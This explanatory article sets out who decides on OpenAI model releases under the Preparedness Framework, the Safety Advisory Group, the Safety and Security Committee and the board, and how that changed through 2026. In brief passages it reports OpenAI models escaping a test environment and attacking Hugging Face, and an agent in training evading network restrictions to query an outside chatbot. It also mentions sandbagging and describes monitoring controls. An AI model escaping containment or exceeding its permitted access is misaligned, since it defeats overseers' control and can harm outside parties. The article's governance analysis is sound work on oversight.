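# OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the Preparedness Framework: who decides whether a model is released

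## What are the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee?

By default, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to release a new AI model. A committee of directors can delay the release, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set out most of its process for deciding whether to release a model in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from December 18, 2023, and version 2, *Preparedness Framework*, dates from April 15, 2025. Under the policy, staff test the company's most advanced models for a few dangerous abilities. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and recommends what to do, and the chief executive decides. The Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Its members sit on the board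 of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

### What the framework is for

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harms, which OpenAI defines as those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms, such as a model helping someone write scam emails, under other policies. The 2023 version used the same figure for economic damage but defined human harm more vaguely, as the severe harm or death of "many individuals".

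Size alone does not put a danger on the list. Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to the harm.
- OpenAI can build or adopt tests that follow the capability closely.
- The harm is severe in the sense just given.
- The harm is "net new": nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
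- The harm strikes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

Three areas of capability meet all five, and OpenAI calls them Tracked Categories. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, so that they can create a known biological or chemical threat. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with lab equipment attached, completes the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat without a human. |
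| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. | Without a human, the model finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. |
| AI self-improvement | The model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. | The model fully automates AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. |

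In general terms, a High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical capability creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. For each Critical threshold, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

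Both thresholds describe what a model can do without the protections around it. The residual risk is the danger that remains once those protections are in place. OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of version 2. Version 2 still sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the residual risk is small enough, which makes it important who sits on each of the bodies involved.

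The first version of the framework, from 2023, had four categories of danger: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each was graded as low, medium, high or critical. In version 2, OpenAI dropped the two lower grades because they had played no part in running the process. It also dropped persuasion, saying the risks did not fit the definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a second list, the Research Categories, for dangers that OpenAI studies but does not yet hold to the same thresholds. That list also includes "sandbagging", where a model performs differently on a safety test than in real use.

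OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. On August 18, 2026, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

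OpenAI has a second, overlapping policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its risk threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's and includes a risk of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and the loss of human control over a model, which are not Tracked Categories. But for details of who governs a deployment, it refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which defines the bodies below.

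### Who sits in each body

In the 2023 framework, OpenAI assigned testing to a dedicated Preparedness team. The team designed and ran the evaluations, watched for new kinds of risk, forecast how risks would change, and wrote a monthly report for the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. Appendix B of version 2 does not assign any duties to the team by name.

OpenAI disputes a report that its Preparedness team no longer exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." In both accounts, separate senior people are in charge of biological and cyber risk. OpenAI adds that there is also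 a lead for AI self-improvement and that all of them report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The disagreement is over whether this is still one team. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) had already reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety with research under a new vice president.

OpenAI describes the Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of the company's leaders. They assess a model's capabilities and residual risk, and recommend next steps. Members serve one-year terms, which OpenAI's leadership can renew. A chair makes any final decision the group needs to make, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. Neither version of the framework names the members.

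OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would consult the board on these appointments, but version 2 of the Preparedness Framework no longer includes that line. The chief executive therefore chooses the people who advise on his own decisions. This is ordinary for an advisory body, but it means the group is not an outside check.

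OpenAI defines **OpenAI Leadership** as one person, the chief executive (currently Sam Altman) or someone the chief executive designates. This person decides whether to deploy a model, accepts any residual risk on the company's behalf, and provides the money and staff to carry out the framework.

The Safety and Security Committee is a small group of directors who can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports and information. The framework's wording gives the power to reverse a decision to the full board.

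OpenAI now has two boards, one for the Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that has built and sold the models since October 2025. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed that board's members as Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. All but Kolter also sat on the company's board, where he was a non-voting observer. In July, two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined OpenAI's boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

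### How the committee came about

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, is the only director from that board who still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

The first Preparedness Framework appeared the following month. It had no safety committee and gave oversight to the full board, which was to receive the evaluators' monthly reports and the Safety Advisory Group's cases and could overrule the leadership. The basic arrangement, in which the chief executive decides and the board can reverse the decision, is therefore older than the committee.

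OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, and said it had begun training its next frontier model. The timing also drew attention because OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team less than ten days earlier, according to Fortune (2024). Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had led that team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

The original committee had nine members. Four were directors: Taylor (the chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. The other five were senior staff: the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng), alignment science (John Schulman) and security (Matt Knight).

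The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards, after which the company would publish an update on the recommendations it adopted. Two more directors joined during the review. Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, joined in August, when OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment to the board.

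In the committee's first line-up, from May 28 until the change that OpenAI announced on September 16, the person who made release decisions also sat on the committee that advised the board about them. So did Madry, who ran the team that tested the models and produced the evidence. If the committee had wanted to tell the board that a release was a mistake, both would have been in the group drafting the advice.

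The arrangement had some merit. The heads of safety, security and alignment gave the committee the detailed knowledge of OpenAI's systems that a review of internal processes needs, and the committee could only make recommendations. But the company could have had the same expertise without the overlap by having those people brief a committee of outside directors, which is roughly what it did next.

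The overlap probably applied to at least one launch, that of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), posted on September 16, OpenAI wrote that the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and safety test results for o1. The post describes that review in the past tense and the committee's new form in the future tense, which suggests that the old committee reviewed o1 while Altman was still a member.

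The September post also said that, following the 90-day review, OpenAI had adopted recommendations in five areas: independent governance, security, transparency, work with outside organisations, and a single safety framework for developing and monitoring models. The company said it was seeking more staff for round-the-clock security and tighter internal limits on access to information. It was also considering a body through which AI companies could share intelligence about cyber threats. It promised clearly defined criteria for launching a model, within a framework that the committee would approve.

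The first recommendation made the committee an "independent Board oversight committee" with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the five members of staff were no longer on it. Company leaders would now brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee gained a say over launches, including the authority to delay one. OpenAI's post did not explain why Altman left the committee. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* read his departure as an attempt to answer concerns about conflicts of interest, which fits the facts but is an outsider's inference. Fortune (2024) stressed that the committee had gone from making recommendations to holding authority over launches.

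### The committee's members in December 2026

The committee has five known members:

- **Zico Kolter**, chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor
- **Adam D'Angelo**, chief executive of Quora
- **Paul Nakasone**, the retired general
- **Nicole Seligman**, former general counsel of Sony Corporation
- **Paul Christiano**, an AI alignment researcher who led that work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center

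The first four names come from OpenAI's September 2024 announcement. All four were still Foundation directors in June 2026, and OpenAI has announced no departure from the committee. The fifth comes from the OpenAI Foundation's September 2026 announcement that Christiano was joining its board and the committee, which Kolter still chaired. The committee and the Safety Advisory Group were both still operating the following month. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI had just fired, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to both bodies as holders of "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

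None of the five is an OpenAI executive. Altman left the committee in 2024 but kept his seat on the full board, which can reverse his decisions.

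## How does a release decision travel from the evaluators to the board, and how has the route changed since 2023?

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, three parties normally act before OpenAI releases a potentially dangerous model: the staff who test it, the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive. The framework does not require the Safety and Security Committee or the board to do anything before the release.

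### The route under version 2

OpenAI first determines whether the Preparedness Framework applies. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a High or Critical threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only staff will use it. It can also include changes to an old model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or letting customers train it further. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

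Staff then run what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated proxy tests for the dangerous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a preset score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. To try to get as much out of the model as an attacker could, testers use its strongest settings, the best tools available, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may find better ways to draw them out after release.

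The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read the scores. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", a slower and more expensive study such as laboratory work or an attack exercise by human experts. The group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, rather than relying on the scores alone. If it concludes that a model is below High, it can recommend no further action, and nobody has to show that the safeguards are good enough.

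If a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, whether through a malicious user or the model acting on its own, and match each to the protections against it. They also give evidence of how well the protections work, assess the risk that remains and note the limits of their information. To guard against biological weapons, for example, OpenAI might train the model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people who get around the refusals. It might test the refusals by offering outsiders a bounty for breaking them. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse protections it has already built and tested.

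The group then judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It has three options:

- recommend deployment, if it is confident that they do
- ask for more evidence that the safeguards work
- find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend better ones or different conditions for the release

The list does not include a flat "do not release". If the group finds the safeguards too weak, it is supposed to propose something that would make the release safe enough, and to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The 2023 version had similar wording but added that pausing deployment or development was a last resort that might be necessary. Version 2 omits that sentence, although it still calls for a halt to development in some Critical cases.

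Every recommendation goes to Altman, or whoever he designates, for the go/no-go decision. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course, but nothing in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework makes a release wait for a review. The Safety and Security Committee's power to delay a launch comes from outside the framework.

The group does have the final say on a few matters besides which models the framework covers. It approves the threat models, OpenAI's written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides when to order a deep dive on a model that may be near Critical, and whether to seek an independent expert's opinion. These powers let it shape the evidence Altman sees, but they don't give it control over the release. In both versions of the framework, Leadership can decide without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it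 cannot block a decision by delaying its review.

### An emergency under each version

In one of the 2023 document's two imaginary cases, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models. Taking the technique into account, the team forecasts that cybersecurity risk will reach "critical" within six months, once a new model finishes training. It includes the forecast in its report and asks for the fast track. Under this procedure for urgent cases, the Safety Advisory Group handles a report at once and its chair coordinates an immediate response with Leadership.

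The group and the chief executive accept the evidence. OpenAI must then stop training and developing the model until protections bring the risk back down to "high" or lower, and it must tighten security against anyone who now has a reason to steal the model. The group consults the relevant teams and chooses a set of protections. The chief executive approves them, and the board does not overrule him. The team continues to test the model every month, with and without the protections, and concludes that they keep the risk at "high". If OpenAI can find qualified outside auditors, they confirm this before any development that would take the model to "critical".

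Everyone agrees at every step, as they do in the other imaginary case, about persuasion. The examples show the order of events well, but they do not cover the situation where the rules matter most, when the group wants to stop and the chief executive does not.

Under version 2, no named team is responsible for making the same forecast, and there is no monthly report to include it in. OpenAI can still request a fast track, and the group can still order a deep dive. In the 2023 example the forecast was enough to stop work on the model, but it is now unclear whether work would have to stop. OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for any model that it *forecasts* will reach Critical. The instruction to halt appears beside the Critical threshold itself, so one could read it as applying only once a model reaches that threshold.

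If the halt did apply, OpenAI would have to define a Critical standard of protection before resuming, because the safeguards in version 2 are for High models. Altman would approve the plan. The board would not automatically receive the papers, and the framework would not call for an audit of the evaluations.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. The company reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

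### What changed between the two versions

| | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the advisory group | Leadership appoints it, in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints it |
| Regular reports to the board | The Preparedness team sends one every month | None |
| Documents on a decision | The board receives them without having to ask | The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
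| Outside audits of the evaluations | The board can request them, as can Leadership; the group can set a schedule | OpenAI uses outside testers where it thinks a release warrants them and they are available |
| Condition for release | A risk score of "medium" or lower with protections in place | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Deciding without the group | Leadership can | Leadership can |
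| Reversing a decision | The board can | The board can |

The board has the same power under both versions of the framework, but directors now receive less of the information they need to decide when to use it. In 2023, the chair of the advisory group sent each case to Leadership and shared it with the board, including the group's draft of what to do next. Directors could therefore see, without anyone alerting them, that the chief executive was about to go against the group's advice. Under version 2, the recommendation goes to Leadership, and the Safety and Security Committee has to know that there is something to ask for.

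How much this matters depends on arrangements outside the framework. The briefings that OpenAI promised the committee in September 2024 partly make up for the loss, but the people giving them work for the chief executive, and a briefing on test results need not include the group's objections.

OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority in version 2, in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards. Under the 2023 version, the group was to call for drills at least once a year, partly to see how the company's procedures would hold up under commercial pressure. Attacks on safeguards can find a weak filter, but they are less likely to show whether a manager would give way under a deadline.

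### Can the chief executive release a model that the group considers unsafe?

Version 2 leaves it unclear whether Altman can release a High model if the advisory group finds its safeguards insufficient. OpenAI commits that such a model "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, but Appendix B puts Leadership in charge of "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks".

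Version 2 makes the group "responsible for assessing" whether the safeguards are sufficient. This can reasonably be read to mean that Altman can accept the remaining risk only after the group has found it small enough.

I think the text as a whole points the other way, though.

A negative finding from the group is probably not binding on Leadership. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to version 2 that Leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of version 2, describes the group's role as recommending whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group at all.

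Altman can probably release a High model even if the group considers its safeguards inadequate, but only if he concludes that they are good enough. If he agrees that they fall short, he cannot release it, because the commitment on High models has no exception for that. This limit is weak, because Altman himself decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

The 2023 version left less room for judgment. Staff would rerun the same tests on the model with its protections in place and grade the result against written definitions, and OpenAI would release nothing that scored above "medium". The chief executive had the final say over changes to the scores, so he could in principle have approved a lower grade than the group proposed, but he would have had to defend it against a published definition. In version 2, OpenAI called rerunning the tests a "flawed approach" and moved to judging how well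 each safeguard works. This is probably a better way to find out whether a model is safe, since a skilled attacker can still get harmful answers from a model that refuses every test question. But it also makes it harder to show that a decision broke the rules.

If Altman overruled the group, some people inside the company could find out. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the policy. The public would learn less, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, possibly redacted, but does not specifically promise to disclose that the group objected.

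The rules are stricter when OpenAI wants to relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

### Who can change the framework

Changes to the framework follow the same route as a release. In 2023 the Preparedness team or any other team could propose a change, with draft wording and the evidence for and against it. The group made a recommendation, Leadership decided, and the board could overrule the decision. Version 2 keeps this order but doesn't specify who may propose a change, and adds that OpenAI will review the framework at least once a year.

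The chief executive therefore decides on changes to the rules that apply to his own decisions, unless the board steps in. In September 2024, OpenAI promised that the committee would approve its safety framework, but the amendment procedure in Version 2, published seven months later, does not require this. The committee may well have approved Version 2 anyway.

### Changes since August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. Constantin reported that OpenAI believed the framework no longer fit the systems it was building. OpenAI gave no date for the new version and did not mention any change to who decides whether a model is released.

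OpenAI has introduced a faster way to stop work during training. Automated monitors now watch models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, whenever those models use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff on duty therefore decide whether to stop, whereas the framework's ordinary route would need a report, a recommendation and a decision by Leadership.

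An incident on September 20 suggests that the new procedure was slower in practice. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, the teams took much longer than it allowed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

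Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for extending formal review to training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a "safety case", a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard aspirational and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report mostly inform deployment decisions, so such a requirement would give reviewers something to judge much earlier.

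By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out a fuller sequence, dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reported that a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and that the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, OpenAI's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing it, staff test whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Before public release, staff run further safety tests and review the warnings that monitors raised during staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

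Version 2 already covered some internal use, such as large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. The November reviews add a checkpoint for staff use of frontier models generally. Internal use matters because a model with access to OpenAI's own systems can do damage long before any customer sees it.

The advisory group has a looser role in these reviews than under version 2, which has it assess every deployment that the framework covers. Here it *may* check the decisions at each stage, with the committee overseeing them. However, the group has gained one clear power. Any employee can propose that OpenAI make a safety incident public, and the group decides if people disagree.

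OpenAI's models also receive more outside scrutiny than version 2 requires. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the company's models for alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This partly replaces the audits of 2023, though the framework still gives the board no explicit right to order an audit.

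Version 2 still appears to be in force. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, it linked to the April 2025 announcement of Version 2, and its *Safety* news page showed no newer version among the latest entries on November 10. Appendix B therefore still governs who decides, and OpenAI is late with the update it expected to make before its first Critical model.

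## Who can overrule the chief executive, and where does that power come from?

The full board and the Safety and Security Committee can each overrule Altman on a release. The Preparedness Framework covers only the board's power to do so. The committee's strongest power, to halt a release, comes from outside the framework, and OpenAI confirmed it in an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025.

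### The framework: the board can reverse a decision

Version 2 of the framework lets the committee review Leadership's decisions but gives the power to reverse them to "the Board". Under the framework alone, committee members who thought a model was unsafe would have to persuade the full board, which includes Altman, to act.

OpenAI can rewrite the Preparedness Framework because it is the company's own policy. But the board could overrule the chief executive even if OpenAI deleted the clause that provides for this. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, puts a corporation's business under the direction of its directors, so they can instruct a chief executive or dismiss him, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

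The Safety and Security Committee can do only what the board authorises or what other parties agree to by contract, so its power depends on the exact terms of those authorisations and contracts.

### OpenAI's own statements: the committee can delay a release

OpenAI first described the committee's power over launches in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee would, "along with the full board", oversee launches and have the authority to delay one until safety concerns were addressed. This could mean that either body can order a delay alone, or that they must act together, in which case the committee would add little to the power the board already had.

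By February 2025, OpenAI's description of this power no longer mentioned the board. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which the company prepared for the Paris AI Action Summit, names only the committee as having "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". This favours the first reading only slightly, because the document is a short progress report that links back to the September 2024 statement instead of announcing anything new.

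The power itself comes from a resolution that OpenAI's directors passed on September 15, 2024, the day before the statement. They passed it by unanimous written consent, which means every director agreed in writing instead of voting at a meeting. Altman was a director, so he must have agreed too.

Neither public description specifies who decides when the concerns have been resolved. The committee can hold a model back indefinitely if it makes that decision, but if Altman makes it, a delay is closer to a request that he reconsider.

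### The restructuring agreements: the committee can halt a release

The attorneys general of California and Delaware both had grounds to object when OpenAI restructured in 2025. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, contains the California commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) listed a very similar set the next day.

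On safety, OpenAI agreed that:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and keeps the powers in the September 2024 resolution.
- The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems".
- The company and the nonprofit will sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. (This is in the California memorandum.)
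- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and is not a director of the company.

The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group finds that a model is below High in all three Tracked Categories, and Altman approves its release. The committee could still stop the release because, for example, the model was unusually good at manipulating people, which version 2 of the framework does not track.

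OpenAI said the committee "has and will continue to have" this power. If the committee already had it, the September 2024 statement, which mentioned only delays, understated the authority the board had given it. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, read the deal as giving the committee a "pretty active role," including control of safety procedures, according to KPBS (2025).

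The contract is necessary because the company is now a separate corporation with its own board, and a committee of the nonprofit has no authority over the company's product launches unless the company agrees to it.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the public benefit against returns to shareholders. Under the mission-only duty, OpenAI's directors are supposed to disregard the revenue they would lose by waiting when they discuss whether a model is safe to release. The duty is in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the California Attorney General's memorandum applies it to the company's board and members of the committee but does not mention officers. The duty binds Altman when he votes as a director, but it is less clear whether it binds him when he approves a release as chief executive, which is how releases are normally decided.

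Kolter has a non-voting seat on the company's board. He can attend every meeting of that board and its committees, and he receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This partly makes up for the reports that directors stopped receiving automatically under version 2. But if nobody tells the company's directors that the Safety Advisory Group objected to a release, Kolter will not find out this way either.

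These commitments are harder to drop than a company policy. Disputes over the California memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would decide the remedy. The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. He has no explicit right to veto such a change, but removing the committee's power to halt releases would breach the memorandum.

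The nonprofit also has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of the company's stock. If the company released a model that the committee had halted, the nonprofit could replace the directors who allowed it, and the new directors could replace Altman, but this would take much longer than a product launch.

### The Frontier Governance Framework: legal penalties, but little about who decides

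OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 gives no one new power to overrule the chief executive. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "informed by recommendations" from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, as available and appropriate. If the risks are too high, it must add safeguards before deploying the model. A model with acceptable risks "may be approved", but OpenAI does not specify by whom, so Leadership still decides, as under the Preparedness Framework.

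The document explicitly mentions executive leadership only in the procedure for changing it. Executive leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and several other officers can propose updates, and OpenAI's legal staff run the process. The committee sees material updates "for oversight", a weaker role than the approval power OpenAI promised it in 2024.

The document also gives a role to a third board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union. Its directors oversee the risks for EU purposes and also see material updates, but the framework gives them no explicit power to stop a release.

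OpenAI can face a legal penalty for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has pressed the attorneys general to protect the nonprofit's control. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under that law. A breach of the Preparedness Framework may therefore carry no penalty under SB 53 unless it also breaches the Frontier Governance Framework.

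A million-dollar fine is small for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. A finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably hurt it more.

Not For Private Gain called the newer document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The document leaves out both the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. It also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released to the public. The campaign took these omissions as a sign that OpenAI was backing away from its earlier promises.

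When OpenAI (2026) announced the document that regulators can enforce, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Any company has a reason to keep voluntary promises out of an enforceable document. But this is awkward for anyone relying on the Safety Advisory Group, because its most important duties are in the Preparedness Framework, which carries no penalty for violations.

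### Which board is "the Board"?

OpenAI wrote version 2 of the framework six months before the restructuring, when the nonprofit's board governed the whole organisation. The framework's references to "the Board" could now mean either of two bodies.

The wording of version 2 favors the nonprofit's board as the body that can overrule Altman, because the nonprofit is the same legal entity as before and the committee that version 2 describes still belongs to its board. In practice, the company's board is better placed to overrule him, because he runs the company and its directors have the ordinary authority to instruct him. The nonprofit's directors would have to act through the committee or change the company's board.

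Most directors sit on both boards, so for now the same people would usually decide either way. The difference would matter more if the boards separated, or if OpenAI needed to establish quickly whose vote counted. OpenAI could fix the wording in its planned rewrite of the framework.

### Delaying a release and approving one

The documents use several different verbs for what directors can do, and the choice of verb determines what happens if nobody acts.

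| Power | Who has it | Source | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a decision | The committee | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | The release goes ahead |
| Reverse a decision | "The Board" | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | The release goes ahead |
| Delay a release | The committee, possibly only with the full board | September 2024 statement | The release goes ahead |
| Halt a release or require safeguards | The committee | Restructuring agreements | The release goes ahead |
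| Approve safety and security actions | The committee | Contract that the California memorandum requires | The company should wait |

A right to approve releases gives the company a reason to bring the evidence to the committee, while a power to halt them depends on the committee finding out in time. For example, Altman might approve a model on Monday for release on Thursday without anyone telling the committee. If the committee can only delay or halt releases, releasing the model breaks no rule about the committee's consent. If the committee has to approve the release, the company breaks its contract by going ahead.

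The board can reverse a decision even after the model is released. This works reasonably well for a model on OpenAI's own servers, which the company can switch off, but not for one whose weights people have already downloaded.

It is unclear which kind of power the committee has in practice. The right in the California memorandum is an "effective" approval right, "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring. That wording could describe a formal sign-off on every major release, or a habit of briefing the committee and going ahead if it does not object.

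Outside accounts have tended to choose the stronger reading. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) concluded that the nonprofit had approval rights over safety and security decisions, and *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) said that the committee has the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models. The latter is fair if it means that the committee can have the last word when it objects, but the published documents do not make it the body that decides to release a model. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) described the committee's role more modestly, as "overseeing risk management".

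### What OpenAI has not published

The September 2024 resolution and the contract between the company and the nonprofit would settle most of these questions. OpenAI had published neither by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance with the restructuring agreements. The campaign could not establish whether the contract was in place. California's attorney general should know, because OpenAI has to send him the contract and any important changes to it.

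The resolution should show whether the committee can delay a release without the full board, and perhaps whether the board can override it. The contract should show whether a release has to wait for the committee's approval.

OpenAI had also not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue, which determines how far the approval right and the mission-only duty extend. Depending on the definition, they could cover only changes to safety procedures or almost any decision about a powerful model, including whether to sell it to the military. The campaign asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon and what part it had played in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack.

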